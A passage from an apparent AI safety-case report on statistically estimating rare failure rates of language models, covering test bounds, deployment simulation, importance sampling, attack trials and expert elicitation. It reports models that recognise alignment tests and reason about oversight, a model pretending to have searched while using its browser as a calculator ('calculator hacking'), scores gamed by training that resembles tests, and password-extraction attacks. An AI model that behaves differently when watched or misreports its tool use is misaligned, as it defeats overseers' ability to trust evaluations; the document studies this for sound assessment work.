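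Reliability engineers call the population of uses the operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs and situations that a system meets in real use. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. A probability can therefore be precise but apply to a population of uses that is irrelevant to the safety case. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives, for example, an extremely long answer to prompts generated from a mathematically defined distribution. It presents the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs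 in deployment.

Random sampling is easy to get wrong with language models because repeating the same prompt is so easy. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sends a model each prompt many times. This can catch a model that refuses a harmful request nine times and complies on the tenth, which a single trial would probably miss. But the main comparison uses only about 90 prompts. If each prompt always produced a safe answer or always an unsafe one, 9,000 safe answers from 90 prompts would provide no more evidence about other prompts than one answer per prompt. Broadwater treats the repeats as independent and warns that correlation between them would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

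An imperfect grader can make the measured failure rate too low or too high. A grader that misses half of all failures halves the measured rate. When failures are rare, false alarms distort the rate more. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, the measured rate is about 100 times too high.

When an assessor doubts the judge, good test results can even lower confidence in the system. In the conference talk *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, Littlewood (2007) described an assessor who is 99.6% confident that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. After seeing more than 17,000 tests without a failure, the assessor is only 67% confident. The clean record makes the assessor suspect that the judge is broken, and the assessor believes that projects with broken judges tend to produce worse systems. Littlewood wasn't sure that such beliefs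 occur in practice but found it hard to rule them out.

### What a clean record shows

Now suppose that a test meets every condition and finds no failures. If the system fails on each use with probability *p*, independently of its other uses, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

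The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For a product used 100 million times a day, the bound allows a surprisingly large number of failures.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
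| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, and the test cannot distinguish these possibilities. A single failure among the 3,000 trials would raise the bound from 3/*n*, or 1 in 1,000, to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 in 1,000.

Strictly, the 95% is a property of the method, which gives bounds that hold at least 95% of the time. A safety case needs the assessor's probability that this particular claim is true, which requires a prior, a distribution for *p* before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives almost the same answer. In Littlewood's example, 4,602 clean trials support 99% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, 90% confidence that it is below 1 in 2,000, or 50% confidence that it is below about 1 in 6,700.

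### The limits that engineers found in 1993

Littlewood and Strigini were concerned about airliners, whose critical equipment was usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. They note that even this requirement leaves a chance of about 10% that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer such a failure within 30 years.

Under a prior meant to express complete ignorance, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. It therefore has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. To reach a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would have to run the program for a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

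An assessor can accept less testing only if they start with a strong belief that the software is good, and most of the paper examines where such a belief could come from. One possible source is a development process with a good record. But if the assessor began with no opinion of the process and it has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 11 in 12 after ten successes. Mathematical proof is another possible source, but a proof applies to formal descriptions of the software and its surroundings, and either description may be wrong. According to the paper, combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

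Repairing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain are rare and slow to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repair requires another long test without failures. This problem is worse for an AI developer who retrains a model after each failure, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the failure.

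*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, also concluded that life-critical software would need impractical amounts of testing. They extended the conclusion to fault-tolerant software, in which separately programmed versions back each other up.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explained that the limit in their 1993 argument depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget for testing. They were correcting people who had cited the argument as if it set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. They added that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt was now about the test equipment and whatever judged the results. AI developers are in much the same position, because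 one that can afford 300 million queries still has to trust an automated grader to assess the answers.

### Assessors who will assert very little

The uniform prior commits an assessor to a great deal, even though it seems neutral. For example, it implies a 50% belief that the system fails more than half the time. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only the few prior probabilities that the evidence can justify, then takes the worst result across all priors consistent with them. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out a general solution for on-demand software, in which the worst prior puts all its probability on a handful of points.

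In the simplest case, the assessor asserts only a 90% probability (an invented figure) that the software has no faults and so cannot fail. The other 10% could be spread over any failure rates. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 3,000 is at most 2.6% under any prior that includes the 90%. It reaches 2.6% when the whole 10% is assigned to a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200, which gives the system roughly even odds of passing the test and roughly even odds of failing afterwards. A very high failure rate would give a lower chance, because a system that bad would have failed the test. Under the uniform prior, the chance is 50%.

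Most of that reassurance comes from the asserted 90%. But a single failure shows that the software has a fault, and nothing the assessor asserted rules out a system that fails almost every time. The guaranteed reliability then drops to zero, however many successes surround the failure. To keep a useful guarantee, the assessor would also need evidence that the software is very probably good even if it is imperfect.

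In their main comparison, Salako and Muhammad start from the uniform prior and keep only the probabilities it assigns to three ranges of failure rate. They choose reliability targets that require 4,602 clean trials under the full uniform prior. Under the worst priors that match those three probabilities, the same targets require between about 39,000 and 52,000 trials, depending on the target and the ranges. Dropping the assumption about the prior's exact shape therefore requires about ten times as much testing.

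For a language model, a 90% belief in faultlessness is hard to defend, since the model's output is partly random and training makes almost no output impossible. An assessor could instead assert 90% confidence in some very low failure rate, but would need evidence for it. The method also assumes independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly changed the conservative results.

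### Products with several kinds of use

A single failure rate doesn't show how a general-purpose model's reliability varies across kinds of work. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues divide the work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Results in one subdomain shift the estimates for others in the same domain, because the method assumes they draw on shared skills. It treats separate domains as unrelated. It then weights the success rates by the operational profile to estimate the success rate of the whole system.

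The prior is deliberately imprecise. An assessor might say that reliability in reasoning averages between 0.8 and 0.9, and that this opinion deserves as much weight as 30 to 100 observations. The calculation uses priors from across these ranges and produces a range of results. If the results vary widely, the conclusion still depends heavily on the assessor's opinions because the data have not outweighed them.

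They tried the method on four language models, using two programming benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. The mix of tasks mattered a lot for some models. GPT-4o scored 91% on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other. If nine-tenths of real use resembled the easier benchmark and the rest resembled the harder one, GPT-4o's success rate would be about 87%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same reversal would lower its rate only from 89% to 85%.

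The method's added complexity did little for accuracy. In a simulation with limited data, the right task weights and a true reliability of 0.586, its central estimates ranged from 0.574 to 0.582. A much simpler model that treated each subdomain separately gave 0.578. The band is useful because it shows the influence of the prior. It does not account for a mistaken operational profile, and in the benchmark experiments the task weights came from dataset sizes, not records of real use. The method also assumes that each task begins in a fresh session, which excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

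### Failure rates in ordinary traffic

A developer with a product already in use has a record of what people ask, which is a better basis for a forecast than benchmark sizes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to use such a record. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off just before a reply by the old model. The unreleased model writes that reply instead, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the company checks the forecast by running the same grader on real traffic.

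In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report that forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. The paper attributes most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, such as how the tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

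They also compared the simulation with the baseline of assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The two methods did about equally well overall. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A safety assessor most wants to get these categories right, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

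For a safety case, a record of how far past forecasts missed may be more useful than any single forecast. Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts with outcomes, and for the 20 that concerned GPT-5.4, they finalized the predictions before looking at the results. An assessor can widen the range around a new forecast by the size of past errors.

However, the record does not test the grader. The same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome, so any deception it cannot detect would be missing from both, and the two would still agree. The grader relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and that reasoning may become less revealing in future models. The sample also excluded business customers, programmers who use the model through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. Because the method examines replies one at a time, it would miss failures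 that spread between agents.

OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so estimating anything rarer requires extrapolation. For more common behaviours in the traffic it samples, deployment simulation estimates a frequency, and the error of its past estimates is known. Outsiders can make rougher estimates with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

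### Attack success

Attackers deliberately choose inputs that cause failures, so there is no ordinary traffic to sample. Eshra and colleagues explain that automated attack tools shift the distribution towards prompts that succeed. These tools find severe failures, but their results do not show how probable those failures are under any independently chosen distribution.

Williams and colleagues provide some evidence that hard prompts can be a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, scores on this set predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Deployment simulation predicted it correctly 92% of the time.

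An attack test can still give a probability if its trials are defined correctly. Suppose 60 hired testers of similar skill each spend 40 hours trying to get past a safeguard, and all of them fail. Each tester's whole campaign is one trial, so the upper bound is 3/60, or 5% per campaign. If 200 attackers like them try in a year, up to ten successes a year remain compatible with the result. If the testers sent 30,000 prompts between them, treating each prompt as a trial would give a bound of 1 in 10,000 per prompt. That bound would be nearly meaningless because each tester learned from earlier refusals.

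The 5% is a bound on a probability that is conditional on a certain level of skill, certain tools and 40 hours of effort, and it may not hold for anyone with more of any of these. It also assumes that attackers work separately. If one of them publishes a method that works, the others no longer need 40 hours. The number and skill of the attackers in the risk model have to come from another source.

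### Capability tests and a trial with novices

In a capability test, one working exploit proves that the model can write one, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts used. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on ability. An inability argument requires an upper bound, and the score can serve as one only if the sideclaims about prompting and sandbagging hold.

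A risk model for misuse needs an estimate of how much the AI model helps a person, which even a perfect measure of the AI model's ability would not provide. A randomised trial can measure that help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to building a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. About 5.2% of the people with language models completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

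The difference was not statistically significant, but too few people succeeded to show that the models had no effect. There were four successes in one group and five in the other, so a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8. In a separate analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

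The trial is good evidence against a tenfold improvement, but it is compatible with a doubling. An assessor who entered "no effect" on the branch would ignore the upper half of the interval. It would be better to enter a distribution that covers the interval, conditional on novices doing these tasks with models from mid-2025. The trial sets no bound for the stronger models released since then.

### Tests of alignment

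Alignment tests put a model in an invented situation, such as a chance to deceive its supervisors, and record whether it misbehaves. The developer hopes to learn how the model would act in a real situation of the same kind. The hardest condition for these tests to meet is that the system behaves in tests as it does in use.

Training can make a test score a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model on cases that resembled a particular alignment test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. The researchers also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the training was very different from the test, but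 an assessor who sees only the score can't tell which kind of training produced it.

Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests, and mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

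The model's written reasoning suggests that it often noticed something even when it wasn't asked directly. In the two groups of alignment tests, it reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. It explicitly mentioned a test of its alignment less often, in 1% to 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Nobody can therefore assume that the model would have behaved the same without a test, though these figures don't prove that the test made it behave better.

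Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem, since GPT-5.2 labelled only about 5% of the simulated conversations as tests. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do anything catastrophic, so developers build artificial situations that do. Making a test more relevant to catastrophic risk therefore tends to make it less realistic, and neither kind of test shows how often a model would misbehave in rare, high-stakes situations.

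Passing an alignment test is therefore evidence that a model is well aligned, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a badly aligned model would be to pass. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a model is well aligned, and that a well-aligned model passes 99% of the time. If a badly aligned model would pass 30% of the time, a pass raises the assessor's confidence to 93%. If a badly aligned model would pass 90% of the time because it detects the test, a pass raises it only to 81%. Ten thousand more trials of the same kind would add little, because a model that detects one of them will probably detect the others. The 3/*n* formula would still give a very small number, but it would describe only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

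## Estimating failures too rare to observe in testing

People reportedly send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that, at that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would still occur thousands of times a day. If a test of 3,000 messages found no failures, the 3/*n* bound could only put the rate below 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher than one in a million.

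Estimating a failure rate by counting failures takes more trials as the failures get rarer. To see about ten failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000, testers need a million trials, and the estimated rate still has a statistical error of about 30%.

A failure can be rare because few queries trigger it, or because a query triggers it only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked several downloadable models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer. When it answered each question 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

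Researchers have two main ways to estimate the rate of a failure that would take too many tests to count directly. They can extrapolate from near misses in a test of ordinary size, or they can make the failure more common by a known factor, measure its rate, and divide by that factor.

### Extending a trend from the worst test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed the best-known extrapolation method. A refusal looks the same whether the model had a one in a hundred or a one in a billion chance of complying. They therefore start by estimating, for each test query, the elicitation probability *p*, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score,

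*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities.

Next, they take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 2 in 1,000 for the second. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, the highest values from a wide range of distributions follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share *S* falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

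ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, with *a* negative.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten points. In a deployment of *n* queries, the highest score should be close to the one that a single query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the forecast, and the last step turns the score back into a probability:

*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*))).

As an invented example, suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of one in a million at 1 query in 100, and one in 10,000 at 1 query in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies the same proportional decrease with every further tenfold increase in queries.

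| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have recorded no failures.

A safety case usually needs the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the chance that query *i* causes a failure. A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each give a 63% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one failure by simulating a deployment, drawing ordinary queries from the test results and extreme ones from the fitted line.

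In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four versions of Claude, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Sampling enough answers to estimate these probabilities would have taken too much compute, so they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

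The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 queries, were wrong by a factor of about 20.

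In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which searched sampled answers for keywords, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. But with 100 to 500 answers per query, the experiment could not measure probabilities much below 1 in 500, so the forecasts had less room to be wrong.

None of these deployments was more than 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

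### When the trend misleads

The forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight beyond the last test query. It is too low if risk grows faster than the line and too high if risk grows more slowly. A developer can partly check this by forecasting from a tenth of the test queries and comparing the forecast with the results on the rest.

That check cannot detect a kind of query that is missing from the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of ten billion contains about a hundred. The ten test points could fall exactly on a straight line and the forecast would still be far too low, an error the developer might discover only through an incident.

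Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for just 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so the test has to match the operational profile. Attackers are especially likely to break this assumption, because they change their queries in response to what the model does. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated such a change in a game where prompts are meant to extract a password from a model. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error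 rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

Even ordinary differences in wording can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A test with one wording per question would miss much of this risk.

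They then used 30% of the reworded questions to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But the split was random, so most questions probably had versions in both groups. Forecasting for entirely new questions would be harder.

### Making the failure common and correcting for it

Importance sampling doesn't require a trend. Testers sample answers from an altered model, called the proposal, that fails much more often than the original. They give each failure a weight, which is the original model's probability of producing exactly that answer divided by the proposal's probability of producing it. The estimate is the average weight, with successes counting as zero:

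*P* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *F*(*yᵢ*) × *p*(*yᵢ*)/*q*(*yᵢ*).

Here *p* is the original model's probability for the answer *yᵢ*, *q* is the proposal's, and *F* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the proposal fails 10% of the time, and each failure is 100,000 times as likely from the proposal as from the original. Then 1,000 samples from the proposal contain about 100 failures with a weight of 0.00001 each, so the estimate is about one in a million. Finding about ten failures by sampling from the original model would take ten million samples.

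The grader has to be very accurate. Both models can be about equally likely to give a harmless answer, and that answer then has a weight near 1. If the grader wrongly marked one such answer among the 1,000 as a failure, the estimate would rise from one in a million to one in a thousand.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the name "low probability estimation" to the problem of estimating how often a model's output has some property when that property is too rare to sample. The inputs come from an exactly specified distribution. Using very small language models, they estimated how often random strings of text would make a particular token (a word or part of one) the model's top prediction. These events are harmless, but Wu and Hilton could check the estimates against reference rates from 4.3 billion runs, which ranged from 1 in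 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. The reference rates for the rarest events are rough because those events occurred only about four times. Each estimation method then had 65,536 runs, too few to expect even one occurrence.

Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produced the token, did best. The alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding any failures. Its main version splits the model's internal state just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns tens of thousands of observed states into billions of synthetic ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

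Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because a probability can be easy to estimate even when a search has no realistic chance of finding an example. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output from a good cryptographic hash function, but treating the outputs as random gives the probability. A search-based estimate would be zero because the search would find no such input.

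Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that on the same benchmark, importance sampling often returned false zeros for the rarest events, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate them. Wu and Hilton's comparison had made these errors less visible by first adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference rates, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method had less bias, but its errors varied more from one event to another. The best method depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. In a safety case, a false zero could remove a real hazard from the total, so an assessor may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

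### Estimates for full answers

Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities for whole answers rather than single tokens. They built the proposal by shifting the target model's internal activations towards harmful answers, which requires access to the model's weights. With 1,000 samples per question, their estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples, and across their benchmarks the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting. But 10,000 samples cannot check a probability far below 1 in 10,000, and one of their estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by counting any practical number of samples.

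Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could establish separately. As the proposal, they used a copy of the model retrained to make the event more likely. They covered more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on two fairly small models. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, after accounting for retraining. For the rarest events on the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16.

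They also compared it with the approach in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which revises answers bit by bit in a random walk towards the event. The walk never reached events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

All importance sampling depends on the proposal failing in the same ways as the original model. Suppose the original fails in two ways, and the proposal often reproduces the rarer one but almost never the more common one. The samples will contain many failures with similar weights, so the estimate will look reliable but be much too low. Yang and colleagues warn that checking the observed weights cannot detect failures that never appeared in the sample.

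*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code still write insecure code. The method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's token probabilities, and continues in that direction until insecure code is common. The researchers count failures at that point and extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly along the way. The same samples also give an importance sampling estimate of the fine-tuned model's failure rate.

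With about 1,000 labelled answers per batch, 37 of the 41 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. The table shows five of the twelve harder cases, in which the model wrote whole functions. Each estimate appears as a multiple of the direct count, so 1 is an exact match.

| Direct count of failures | Share of those failures that the altered model reproduced | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
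|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 72 in 10,000 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the importance sampling estimate is too low by a factor of 77. Its 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, so an assessor without that count would have thought the estimate was precise. In the second row, the estimate is too high, which happens when a rare kind of failure turns up once and its very large weight dominates the average.

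A large gap between the two estimates shows that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both come from the same batch of failures. In the third row, for example, the estimates differ by only a factor of three, but both are far too low.

Liu and colleagues use the original model instead of an altered one. They generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem likely to end in failure and drop some of the others. They redistribute the weights so that the total stays the same. For example, if a partial answer with a weight of 1/100 becomes five copies, each gets 1/500. The estimate is correct on average whatever rule decides which answers to copy, but with a poor rule, most runs can return zero while an occasional run returns a large number.

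Except for the work on single tokens, these methods estimate the failure rate for one fixed prompt or a small set of prompts, so any estimate of the failure rate in deployment still depends on how well those prompts match the operational profile.

### Estimates from outside the model

Eshra and colleagues study extremely long answers with a method that needs only prompts and responses. Outsiders can therefore use it on commercial models, whose weights and token probabilities they usually cannot see. The method reaches the rare event, an extremely long answer, through a series of less rare ones.

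The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting began with 1,000 generated prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. Varying the prompts behind those answers produced a new set whose answers were all at least that long. The longest tenth of these had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set had at least 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability that a generated prompt leads to an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, and the estimate took 3,700 queries. For GPT-5.4, the estimated probability was 1.3%, from 1,900 queries.

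This works when severity increases gradually, as length does. If a failure had no milder version, the search would have nothing to guide it. Eshra and colleagues compared the estimates with direct sampling in four configurations and found that they agreed, but they don't claim the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. Using a different language model to define the prompt distribution changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

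### Training a model so that its worst failures are predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum tried to make forecasts more accurate by changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small mock test and a large mock deployment. For each split, they used Jones and colleagues' line to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment from the test. They then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

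A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run of the password game, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise a risk score.

They set up the game so that the original forecast would usually fail. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The new method reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for simply training the model to leak less. It had no advantage over ordinary training for an agent that had to avoid traps in a simple grid world, where it reduced the error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training by a factor of 15. On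 the toxic user prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

The improvement depends on having examples of the rare, dangerous prompts during training. If a kind of attack that the developer never sampled occurs in deployment, the scores for that attack can still lie far above the line.

Training on a risk score also makes that score weaker evidence. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. A developer who used this training in a safety case would need a similar check, with a measure that was not used in the training.

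## Eliciting probabilities from experts and language models

The cyber argument that Barrett and colleagues rebuilt includes the claim that the developer will take its AI system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false. Nobody can estimate the probability of this by sampling, because it depends on whether executives would give up the revenue, so somebody has to judge it. Expert elicitation uses structured methods to get such judgements, and nuclear analysts have long relied on it. For NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of five nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years, as Lorenz and Fritz (2026) recount in *Scalable Delphi*.

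Jackson and colleagues think AI researchers use elicitation partly to make up for weak evaluations, so experts guess at things a better test could have measured. That criticism is fair for many claims, but no test would show what a company's executives will do in a crisis.

### From a claim to a number

The question must be more precise than the claim. "Offline" could mean closed to new users or closed to everyone, and the day could begin when an engineer first suspects a problem or when the board accepts that there is one. Two experts who interpret the question differently could give very different probabilities even if they agree completely about the company. A good test of the question is whether someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what it meant.

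Testing the questions first also helps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 survey of 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The organisers had planned to count financial losses of $10 billion or more as catastrophic, until a pilot showed that estimates of current damage already exceeded that figure.

Experts should write down their reasons, for and against, before they give a number. Someone who starts with a number tends to look for reasons to keep it. Written reasons also let a reviewer tell whether two experts disagreed about the facts or understood the question differently.

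Asking for quantiles often works better than asking for a single probability. For the shutdown, an expert might give a 5% chance that it takes less than 3 hours, a 50% chance that it takes less than 12, and a 95% chance that it takes less than 48. A lognormal distribution with those quantiles gives a 79% chance of finishing within a day. If the expert had earlier called finishing within a day "almost certain", they would have to reconsider one of the two answers.

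*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a confidence that the truth lies within the range. Letting experts choose that confidence is supposed to reduce overconfidence. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

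The last step is to combine the answers, and for rare events the choice of average matters a lot. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000, the ordinary mean is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 1 in 1,000.

### Giving more weight to better experts

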